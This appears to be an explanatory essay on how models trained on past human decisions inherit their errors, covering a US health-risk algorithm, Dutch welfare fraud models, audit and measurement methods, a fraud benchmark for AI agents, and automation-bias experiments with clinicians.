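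In the economics lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) explains the reasoning behind such a system. If the patients with the greatest needs also benefit most, the hospital only has to predict who they will be. But a developer needs a measure of need, and this one chose total medical spending. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year.

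Outside researchers normally see only a commercial model's output, but Obermeyer and colleagues could also see its inputs, its label and the patients' health records. They checked just over 100,000 yearly risk scores in two ways.

The algorithm looked fair when its scores were compared with spending. Black patients went on to cost about the same as white patients with similar scores, or slightly more. At the median score, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

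When the researchers compared the scores with health, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more chronic illnesses, higher blood pressure, and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. An algorithm that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

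To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Whether this is inherited error depends on why spending was lower. Part of the gap may exist because doctors offered Black patients less treatment for the same illness, in which case the algorithm repeated their mistake. But some patients may have stayed away because they lacked transport, could not leave work or distrusted the health system. Their low spending would then not reflect a misjudgement by anyone who treated them. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on both causes, and note that Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but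 more emergency visits and dialysis. They could not say how much each cause contributed.

The researchers also could not observe who would have gained most from the extra help. In their simulation, they measured need by the number of chronic illnesses, which is itself a proxy label, though much closer to the programme's purpose. A different measure of need would have given a figure other than 46.5%.

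The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The two groups then tried a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions, which removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure. They did not need to change the inputs, because the fault was in the label. An organisation would never find this kind of fault if it tested its model only against the label used in training.

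### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

A model trained on a label other than an expert's judgement may find something that judgement misses. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tried this for people with knee osteoarthritis in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*.

Doctors had long known that Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists judged to be equally bad. Radiologists make that judgement on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which grades visible damage from 0 to 4 and dates from research on white British patients in the 1950s. The extra pain might have come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from visible damage in the knee that the scale ignored.

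A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades could not have distinguished between these explanations, because its predictions would have omitted whatever the scale omitted. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. They then measured how much of the pain gap disappeared when they compared patients with similar grades or similar network scores. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap between Black patients and others, while the network's scores accounted for 43%. The improvements were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

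This is good evidence that the X-rays contained information about pain that the grades did not capture. The radiologists may have applied the scale carefully and correctly and still produced a systematic error, as the claims reviewers would if the insurer's handbook had a rule to distrust handwritten receipts.

A patient's report is also an imperfect label, because pain varies from day to day and depends on more than the joint. The study could not show which features of the knee cause the extra pain, or whether patients would do better if surgeons used the network's score to decide whom to operate on. More than half of the gap remained unexplained. Because the network was a research model, the study provides no evidence on what doctors would do when its score disagreed with the usual grade.

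### Rotterdam's welfare model

Auditors in Rotterdam could examine how the welfare fraud model worked, but they could not check its answers because welfare fraud has no equivalent of an X-ray that a researcher can look at again.

The city pays benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them by their risk of breaking the rules, using a model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. Each year it selected about 1,000 of those with the highest scores for investigation. In some investigations officials only checked documents, while in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years requesting the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the source code of a file of charts.

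The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which describes the joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED. The label recorded whether investigators had found a breach. It was closer to an outcome label than the gradings at St George's were, but it did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form.

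The way the city chose people to investigate could also have distorted the label. It used random samples, anonymous tips and themed checks, such as looking at every man in a particular postcode. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. If the city investigates 100 men at random and 100 women after tips that are right half the time, it finds 20 breaches among the men and 50 among the women. A model trained on the results would treat women as two and a half times as risky, even though the investigators judged every case correctly. Lighthouse Reports gives a similar example but could not tell whether anything like it had happened, because it did not know how the city had selected each person. But the selection had made the data unrepresentative, since about half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients.

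The shortage of young people in the data was a more obvious problem. The data should have included about 880 people under 27 to match their share of recipients, but it had only 52. Age was nevertheless the most influential input, and the model gave younger people higher scores. With so few examples, the pattern it learned may have been due to chance. Errors caused by this sampling fault need not come from anyone's earlier misjudgement.

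Human judgement also entered the model through its 315 inputs, 54 of which came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, including remarks about a person's appearance. The model can learn from accurate labels that a prejudiced remark predicts nothing, so the remark does not necessarily raise the score. It becomes harmful if the same prejudice also affected who was investigated or what investigators recorded. For one general comment field, the system recorded any comment as a 1 and a blank as a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as the opposite comment.

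To test how these inputs affected the scores, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, changed one characteristic for everyone and compared the results. When it changed only sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in the top tenth. When it changed the fields on language skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to do so as people with good Dutch. The method also separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of things that tend to accompany it. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing parenthood alone gave a factor of only 1.09 for people with one child. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts about parents' lives, such as their past relationships.

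These tests show that the model treated people differently because of their sex and language, but not whether its predictions for women or for people with poor Dutch were too high. Checking that would require the labels, preferably for people the city had investigated at random. The city withheld the labels on privacy grounds, so Lighthouse Reports could not compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men. Inherited error is plausible in Rotterdam, but the audit could not establish it. Unequal treatment may still be unlawful or unjust even when a prediction is accurate.

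The evidence of poor accuracy is stronger. In its own evaluation, the city found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If that figure refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, 100 investigations would have found about 32 breaches using the model and 21 using random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, described the model's performance as "essentially random guessing" after looking at a chart of it.

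Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after a critical external review and after its own tests had found biases it could not remove. The city had changed the inputs four times by then. In its reply to Lighthouse Reports, it acknowledged that the language fields were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background and said it was working on a replacement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019 to replace the caseworker who decides which benefit applications to investigate. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to bother fewer innocent people while catching a greater share of incorrect applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, ran bias tests and sought the views of a council that included benefit recipients.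 The council objected to the project and asked the city to stop it.

The model had only 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid close substitutes such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model trained on past cases labelled by whether they had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so an investigator's old misjudgement could become a wrong label. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the share of suspicious cases would be far lower in use than in training.

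#### The first model and the caseworkers

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

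The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

This pattern does not fit the simple explanation that the model copied prejudice in past decisions. It could fit the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described, if caseworkers had sent women and Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds. But it could also have come from a real difference in how often applicants made mistakes, or from investigators judging non-Dutch applicants too harshly. In the last case, the model would have inherited the investigators' error.

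Figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the first model show why the audit could not choose between these explanations.

| What the figure measures | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the model flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| People it wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| People it flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
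| People with nothing to investigate, as a share of those it flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The rows are consistent because the same figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When these rates differ, a useful but imperfect model cannot in general equalise all four measures. The city chose to equalise the second, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. The first model was biased by that standard. But the table depends on the 60% and 47% being correct, and they would be wrong if past investigators were unfair.

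#### What reweighting changed

The city tried to correct the gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases it did the reverse. This made Western applicants appear riskier, and non-Western applicants safer, in the training data than in the original records.

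In tests on the earlier applications, this almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. It did little for men, and it widened the gap between parents and other applicants (last row of the table). Parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off.

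Reweighting also leaves every label unchanged. If an investigator had wrongly recorded a fault in someone's application, the case still counted as a fault, but with more or less weight. The method can therefore offset the effect of inherited errors on a group's average without identifying any of them.

The tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Encouraged by the results, the city entered Smart Check in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an automatic translation of the entry, claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at picking out applications to investigate. The entry also describes instructions and training meant to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

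#### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications.

| | Sex | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women wrongly flagged more often | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |
| First model, earlier applications | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
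| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Little change for men | Dutch and non-Dutch about equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The pilot did not produce the equal treatment the city had hoped for or the greater accuracy it had claimed.

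The pilot did not clearly disprove the city's claim that the model treated groups more equally than staff did. That claim rested on tests before the pilot, and a fair comparison would need caseworkers to screen the same new applications without seeing the model's advice. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which rules out such a comparison, but Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to the register, employees checked the applications that the model had flagged, but their checks could not show which applications caseworkers would have flagged by themselves. The pilot does show that the model's errors now fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had. The register entry, last changed in September 2025 and marked "out of use", still includes the original claim but not the pilot's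 result.

Suspicious cases were much more common in the training data than among new applicants, so a threshold that suited the old data would flag too many people. This probably explains the excess of flagged applications without any inherited error. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have raised the threshold. But the difference in how common suspicious cases were would not explain why the bias changed direction.

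Nobody has established why it did. The city's applicants may have changed, the correction for nationality may have had effects on new cases that it did not have on old ones, or the result may be due to chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. It would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often than men, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise about 15% of the time if the model treated both sexes alike. The true counts may differ from these, but a pilot of this size is better at revealing a large failure than at measuring differences between groups.

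The audit had other limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the earlier results. The count of wrongful flags also depended on employees who decided whether a flagged application needed investigation. If they knew the model had flagged it, automation bias could have led them to confirm some flags they would otherwise have rejected, making the model look more accurate than it was.

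Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although the project's manager had wanted another year to improve the model. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which it had found more likely to flag women and Dutch nationals wrongly. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

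## How to measure inherited error

Organisations often test a model trained on past decisions by measuring how closely it matches other past decisions held out of its training. This test cannot reveal inherited error because it counts every repeated mistake as a success.

Suppose past reviewers decided 1,000 yes-or-no cases and got 100 wrong. The model repeats 80 of those errors and makes 20 new ones on the other 900 cases.

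| | Model right | Model wrong | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right (900 cases) | 880 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Reviewers wrong (100 cases) | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| All 1,000 cases | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The model agrees with the reviewers in 96% of the 1,000 cases (880 where both are right and 80 where both are wrong), but it is right in only 90%. A perfect model would agree with the reviewers in only 900 cases, because the reviewers are wrong in the other 100. An organisation that judged models by agreement would therefore choose the model that copies the reviewers' mistakes over a perfect one.

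The sign of inherited error is the gap between the model's error rate on cases the reviewers had got wrong (80%) and its error rate on cases they had got right (2.2%). Overall accuracy does not reveal this gap, because another model could also be right 90% of the time but err equally often on both kinds of case.

Some organisations save money by re-examining only the cases where the model and the past reviewers disagree. Here, re-examining those 40 cases would reveal 20 errors by people and 20 by the model, but none of the 80 shared errors, which are among the 960 cases where the two agree. About one in twelve of those 960 cases is wrong, so a random sample of 120 of them would include about ten errors.

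Even a large gap does not prove that the training labels caused the errors, because some cases are hard for everyone, as when a scan is too blurred to show a tumour. One check is to train a second model on corrected decisions, with the same inputs and method. If it gets most of the 80 cases right, the old labels caused the errors. If it makes the same mistakes, the inputs probably lack the necessary information.

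All these calculations need a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the right answer, made independently of the model and the original decision. Researchers seldom obtain one. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), researchers commonly acknowledge in papers on algorithmic fairness that their labels might be biased, but they rarely measure the bias.

### Asking experts to decide again

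The most direct way to obtain a reference standard is to have several experts decide a random sample of old cases again. They should see the full file, but neither the original verdict nor the model's recommendation. Otherwise automation bias can enter the standard, as it may have done in Amsterdam's pilot. The sample should also include both cases that the model flagged and cases that it did not, so that the experts cannot infer the model's recommendation from a case's inclusion.

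Using several experts reduces random error, but not errors that they all share. If three experts each misjudge 10% of cases, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong in only 2.8%. But suppose the experts share the old reviewers' misconception about all 80 cases that both the reviewers and the model got wrong. They will then record only 20 past errors, none of which the model repeated, so the model will appear to be 98% accurate and to have inherited no errors. If the experts share the misconception in only 40 of the 80 cases, the model will appear to be 94% accurate and to have repeated two-thirds of past errors, when it actually repeated four-fifths.

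For this reason, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, reject the common practice of pooling the decisions of the people under review. They prefer a panel with more expertise, less time pressure and a better deliberation process, such as senior recruiters who study a pool of candidates for as long as they like. Such panels are expensive, and in medicine researchers reserve them for selected clinical studies. Seniority also does not guarantee independence. If the insurer's senior staff taught the junior staff to distrust handwritten receipts, the panel needs someone from outside the department.

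Experts may also disagree because the question has no single right answer. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) lists radiology and misinformation detection as fields that often lack a unique gold standard. An organisation can record each expert's answer before any discussion, then calculate the model's error rates twice, resolving disputed cases first in the model's favour and then against it. If the two results lead to different conclusions, the sample is not enough to decide between them.

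A reference standard can also help to explain why the reviewers went wrong. *Fairness On The Ground* adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to look for bias in labels that people provide. The theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they require before acting:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of fraudulent claims that reviewers reject, F is the share of genuine claims that they reject, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In an invented example, reviewers reject 80% of fraudulent claims and 10% of genuine ones when the claims are made online. For claims made by phone, they reject 95% and 30%. Sensitivity is almost the same, at 2.12 online and 2.17 by phone, so reviewers distinguish fraudulent claims from genuine ones about equally well in both cases. But the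 threshold falls from 0.22 online to −0.56 by phone, so they need much less evidence to reject a phone claim. A model trained on these decisions can learn the lower threshold if its inputs include how each claim was made. Because sensitivity barely differs, extra training in spotting fraud would not correct the reviewers' lower threshold for phone claims.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes a later event shows the correct answer, as when a biopsy finds cancer or a bank reverses a payment that a cardholder disputed. Such outcomes do not depend on the judgment of an expert panel, but they have other flaws.

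The most serious problem is selective labels. An insurer seldom learns whether a claim it rejected was valid, so in the example of the handwritten receipts, outcomes would reveal few, if any, of the 650 or more wrong rejections.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds intervention effects, which arise when a decision changes the outcome that people later use to judge it. Suppose a doctor correctly sees that a patient is in danger and orders close monitoring, and the patient recovers because of it. The record then shows no harm to the patient, so the doctor's correct judgement looks like a false alarm. The paper found that research on how people and algorithms decide together had largely overlooked such differences between the recorded label and what experts care about.

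An outcome may also be another person's decision. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* gives the example of promotions as a measure of skill at work. Managers decide who is promoted, so a company that checks its hiring model against later promotions may be comparing one set of human biases with another.

Choosing when to measure also involves a tradeoff. An insurer that waits a year will discover more of the fraudulent claims it paid, but its results will describe the model and claims from a year earlier.

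### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Differences between reviewers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims with handwritten receipts and randomly assigns 100 to each of two analysts. The lenient analyst pays 60, and three of those later prove fraudulent. The strict analyst pays 20, and one of those later proves fraudulent.

Random assignment makes the two sets of claims alike on average. The lenient analyst paid 40 more claims than the strict analyst, including two more fraudulent ones, so about 38 of the strict analyst's 40 extra rejections were wrong. The insurer learns this without investigating any of the claims the strict analyst rejected. If the insurer's model also rejects nearly all claims with handwritten receipts, it repeats the strict analyst's error.

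The inference fails if the insurer gives its strictest analyst the most suspicious claims, or if the two analysts disagree about which claims are suspicious as well as how many to reject. It also shows nothing about the 40 claims that the lenient analyst rejected. With so few frauds, the result could easily be due to chance.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of variation to compare models with people. Its method, called contraction, can be applied to bail decisions. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100, and 12 of those 70 fail to return to court. The researcher ranks the lenient judge's 90 by the model's predicted risk and removes the riskiest 20. The researcher knows how the remaining 70 behaved because the lenient judge released them all. If only eight of them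 failed to return, the model chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

This works only for release rates up to that of the most lenient judge. It also treats the ten defendants she detained as ones the model would have detained, although the model might have released some of them and detained others instead.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City. They trained an algorithm on what defendants did after release, not on the judges' decisions, and measured crime mainly by failure to appear in court. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those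 released failed to appear.

The extra defendants whom stricter judges detained also came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the next riskiest. This is evidence that the judges misjudged risk, and a model trained to predict their decisions could have learned the same misjudgements. But it also weakens comparisons like the one between the two analysts, which assume that stricter decision-makers go further down the same list. The gains came from a simulation, so they show what better predictions could achieve, not what judges would do if given those predictions.

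### Auditing at random

An organisation that can afford investigations can avoid many of these assumptions by choosing some cases at random, regardless of what the model recommends, and investigating them fully. The sample has to include both cases that the system would have cleared and cases that it would have blocked, because a model may have inherited only one kind of error, either wrongly clearing cases or wrongly blocking them.

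Claims can have different chances of being audited, as long as the organisation knows those chances. If it audits a random 5% of cleared claims and 50% of blocked ones, it counts each audited cleared claim 20 times and each audited blocked claim twice. If staff pick the claims that look odd, the audit has selective labels again. Even a random audit will miss fraud that investigators cannot detect.

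Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, works out how many audits an organisation needs and how recent they must be. Deng considers a fraud team that approves payments with low scores automatically, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. In his framework, a range of scores stays with the analysts until random audits justify automating it. For automatic approval, the condition is:

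upper limit on the error rate in the audits + (assumed change per period × average age of the audits) ≤ acceptable error rate

An upper limit is necessary because a small sample can look good by luck. If an audit finds no errors at all, the minimum number of cases is

n = ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − (α − ρ)), rounded up,

where α is the acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of authorising an unsafe action and ρ is the allowance for change since the audits. For a single test with δ at 5%, an organisation that accepts 2% fraud among approved payments needs 149 clean audits. One that accepts 0.1% needs 2,995. If the 2% limit has to cover one percentage point of possible change, the requirement doubles to 299, and if the allowance uses up the whole limit, no number of audits is enough. These are best cases. Any error in the sample raises the requirement, and so does testing several thresholds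 on several dates, because Deng divides δ among all the tests.

#### Why old audits lose value

The allowance for change has to be an assumption, because Deng proves that past audits and current scores cannot by themselves guarantee anything about the current error rate. If fraudsters changed their methods this morning without affecting the scores, the organisation would see nothing different from yesterday, yet the payments it is about to approve could all be genuine or all fraudulent.

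An organisation can gather more evidence by looking further back, but then the evidence is older. If investigators take three days to return a result and the organisation pools 25 days of results, the average audit is 15 days old.

One of Deng's worked examples uses audits of almost exactly that age. In a set of online payments, 6,643 audits had found 85 errors, a rate of 1.28%. The upper limit on the error rate was 1.906%, just inside the acceptable 2%. Assuming no change over time, the framework automatically approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, of which 41, or 1.48%, were fraudulent. If the organisation had assumed that the error rate might rise by just 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper limit would have been about 2.06%, and analysts would have kept reviewing payments in that range of scores.

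The effect was large in most of the data sets Deng tested. The table gives the average share of cases the framework would automate. Each column assumes a different amount of change per period, measured as a fraction of the acceptable error rate.

| Data set (length of a period) | No change | 1% change | 2.5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (day) | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
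| Card payments (hour) | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (time step) | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 0% |
| Synthetic account applications (month) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the periods differ in length. Before running the test in the last row, Deng predicted that automation would fall to zero at 10%, but it hardly moved. He concluded that organisations cannot all use the same figure to decide when to return work to their analysts.

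Choosing too small an allowance is dangerous. In one set of simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the acceptable level, an organisation that wrongly assumed no change authorised the unsafe action in up to 99.96% of trials. The maximum was 60.59% when it allowed for half the true change and 4.06% with the correct allowance. Deng tried to estimate suitable allowances from the earlier part of three data sets, but the records were too sparse to be useful. The choice therefore rests on judgement, which is a weakness because the framework is meant to constrain judgement.

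Audits also take up the analysts' time that automation is supposed to save. For the online payments, with results after three days, people had to review 27.0% of cases when the organisation audited 5% of them. At an audit rate of 10%, this fell to 23.2% because better evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, it rose to 37.6% because the audits had become the main burden. Slow results also make audits less useful. For the card payments, at a 10% audit rate, the share of periods and thresholds with enough evidence to automate fell from 25.4% with immediate results to 2.9% with a seven-hour delay.

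Deng simulated both the audits and the delays, using public or synthetic data with known labels, so the results do not show how real analysts or investigators would perform. The framework also limits the number of errors but not their cost. Among approved payments in the card data, the share of money lost to fraud was about three times the share of payments that were fraudulent.

### Estimating what reviewers would have decided

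A random audit of new cases measures the model's errors, but it cannot by itself show that the model inherited them. To show this, the organisation also needs to know what its reviewers would have decided without the model. It can have an ordinary reviewer decide each audited case without seeing the recommendation, or it can try to predict the reviewer's decision.

Dong and colleagues developed a prediction method for organisations that have many past decisions but only a few cases with a reference standard. The two sets need not overlap. The method estimates, in four steps, whether a reviewer makes a certain kind of error more often for one group of people than for another.

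1. For each reviewer, train a separate model on that person's past decisions. The method relies on each model to inherit its reviewer's errors.

2. Correct the distortions that training adds. A model may exaggerate a reviewer's habits, so Dong and colleagues adjust its threshold for each group. They make the ratio of recall to precision the same for every group and every reviewer. Recall is the share of the reviewer's rejections that the model predicts, and precision is the share of predicted rejections that the reviewer really made. Dividing one by the other gives the number of rejections predicted for each rejection made, so the adjustment stops the model from overstating rejections in one group more than in another.

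3. Apply the adjusted models to the cases with a reference standard. This gives an estimate of what each reviewer would have decided.

4. Compare those estimates with the right answers, separately for each group.

Suppose the reference cases include 40 fraudulent claims from a northern district and 40 from a southern one. The model of one reviewer rejects 32 of the northern claims and 20 of the southern ones. Its true positive rates, the shares of fraudulent claims it rejects, are 80% and 50%, so the estimated bias is 30 percentage points.

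Dong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method ranks reviewers correctly by how biased they are. In their experiments it did at least as well as the alternatives, including Confident Learning, a widely used technique for finding wrong labels. Confident Learning assumes that errors are random among cases with the same true answer, which isn't true when reviewers share a prejudice.

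The method works only under demanding conditions. The reviewers' cases and the reference cases must come from the same population, which rules out a reviewer who receives only the difficult claims. The models must also have the right mathematical form. If they do, according to the proof, a model's prediction adds no information about the truth once the reviewer's decision is known. Goldberg's results give reason to doubt this for inconsistent reviewers, because most of his models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. A model of an inconsistent reviewer may therefore make the reviewer look more accurate than he is, although his systematic errors should remain visible. The method also has trouble with reviewers who rely on something missing from the data, such as a customer's tone of voice, because no model can reproduce those decisions reliably.

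An organisation could also run its main model on the same reference cases and look for errors it shares with the models of the reviewers. This would be weaker evidence than real decisions by people, because all the models would have learned from much the same records and might share errors that came from the training method rather than from the reviewers.

### Testing on simulated records

In a simulation, researchers know the truth about every case, including undetected fraud. For *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food delivery company in New York City with 81 million orders and inserted several kinds of fraud. They gave AI agents only the records that such a company would hold and scored the agents on the consequences of their actions. They wanted to compare the agents, but one of the 210 tasks also shows what can happen when a model learns from past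 decisions.

The agent had to find couriers who stole orders in a list of 308 whom the company's automated risk engine had first warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. The longer of two prompts advised the agent that it could learn to tell thieves from unlucky couriers by looking at how the engine had treated couriers warned in the first half. The hidden records can be used to check how good that advice was.

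| Engine's decision in the first half | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Not deactivated | 254 | 202 | 456 |

The engine was almost always right when it deactivated a courier. But it missed 254 of 453 thieves, and a courier it had not deactivated was more likely than not to be a thief.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the advice. It labeled a courier a thief if the engine had deactivated him or staff had confirmed a theft, and trained several models on those labels. On later cases from the same history, the models reached an AUC of .932, meaning that a courier labeled a thief scored higher than one labeled honest about 93% of the time. Astra then deactivated one courier on the list, who was not among the 78 thieves it was supposed to find.

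The high score did not carry over, partly because the list contained only couriers the engine had missed. A model that has learned to spot what the engine catches will find little there. But the labels may not explain the whole failure, because Astra also applied its own cost thresholds and eligibility rules before acting.

With the shorter prompt, Astra checked the physical evidence of each delivery against the destination building. It deactivated 65 couriers, none of them innocent. Forty were among the 78 thieves, and the other 25 had done something wrong that was outside the task. Across 47 combinations of model and effort setting, the average score was 8.8 out of 100 with the longer prompt and 32.0 with the shorter one. Scores rose in 37 combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in four.

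Tomitsuka and colleagues caution that the longer prompt recommended the historical labels. The comparison therefore shows how a prompt can steer models, not that models choose poor labels without such a recommendation. The shorter prompt also left out the description of the scheme and its economics, and each combination ran only once per prompt. The result also doesn't show that trained classifiers are worse than rules. Still, a manager who tells an analyst to learn from last year's cases gives much the same advice as the longer prompt, and few managers can look up how many thieves last year's process missed.

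Simulated data can also contain clues that real data would not. In another *Argo-Bench* task, agents looked for restaurants that colluded with customers on false refunds. In 664 of the 424,807 refunds for missing items, the company charged the restaurant a share of the cost that matched none of its normal rates. All 664 came from the 98 restaurants where the simulator had inserted refunds, so an agent could find every candidate by looking for the unusual percentages. Tomitsuka and colleagues reported the flaw and did not treat success on the task as evidence that the same approach would work on real fraud.

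An organisation can also test its measurement methods with a simulation. It could generate claims with known answers, simulate reviewers who wrongly reject most handwritten receipts, and train a model on their decisions. It would then run its planned re-review or audit on the results, with realistic sample sizes and delays, and check whether the method finds the planted error. If the method misses it, the organisation has little reason to rely on that method for real claims. Finding the planted error is weaker evidence that the method works, because real reviewers may make mistakes that nobody thought to simulate.

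## Controlled experiments with clinicians

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case and can choose which cases come with wrong advice, so they can count the errors clinicians miss. An audit can show that a model's recommendations are wrong, but not how often the person reviewing them would notice.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed the early experiments in *Automation bias*. Most research had found that computerised advice improved clinicians' overall performance, but Goddard and colleagues warned that it could also introduce new errors, which researchers often failed to recognise. They proposed measuring these errors by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) later used the same measure with pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*,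 and gave the rates in the review as 6% to 11%.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to check, so competing tasks are not necessary for it. They also noted that few studies had reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

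*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which was in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

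| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that had a wrong suggestion. But every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions in the table combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if the very experienced group would have rated 60% correctly without help, right suggestions added about 22 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 15.

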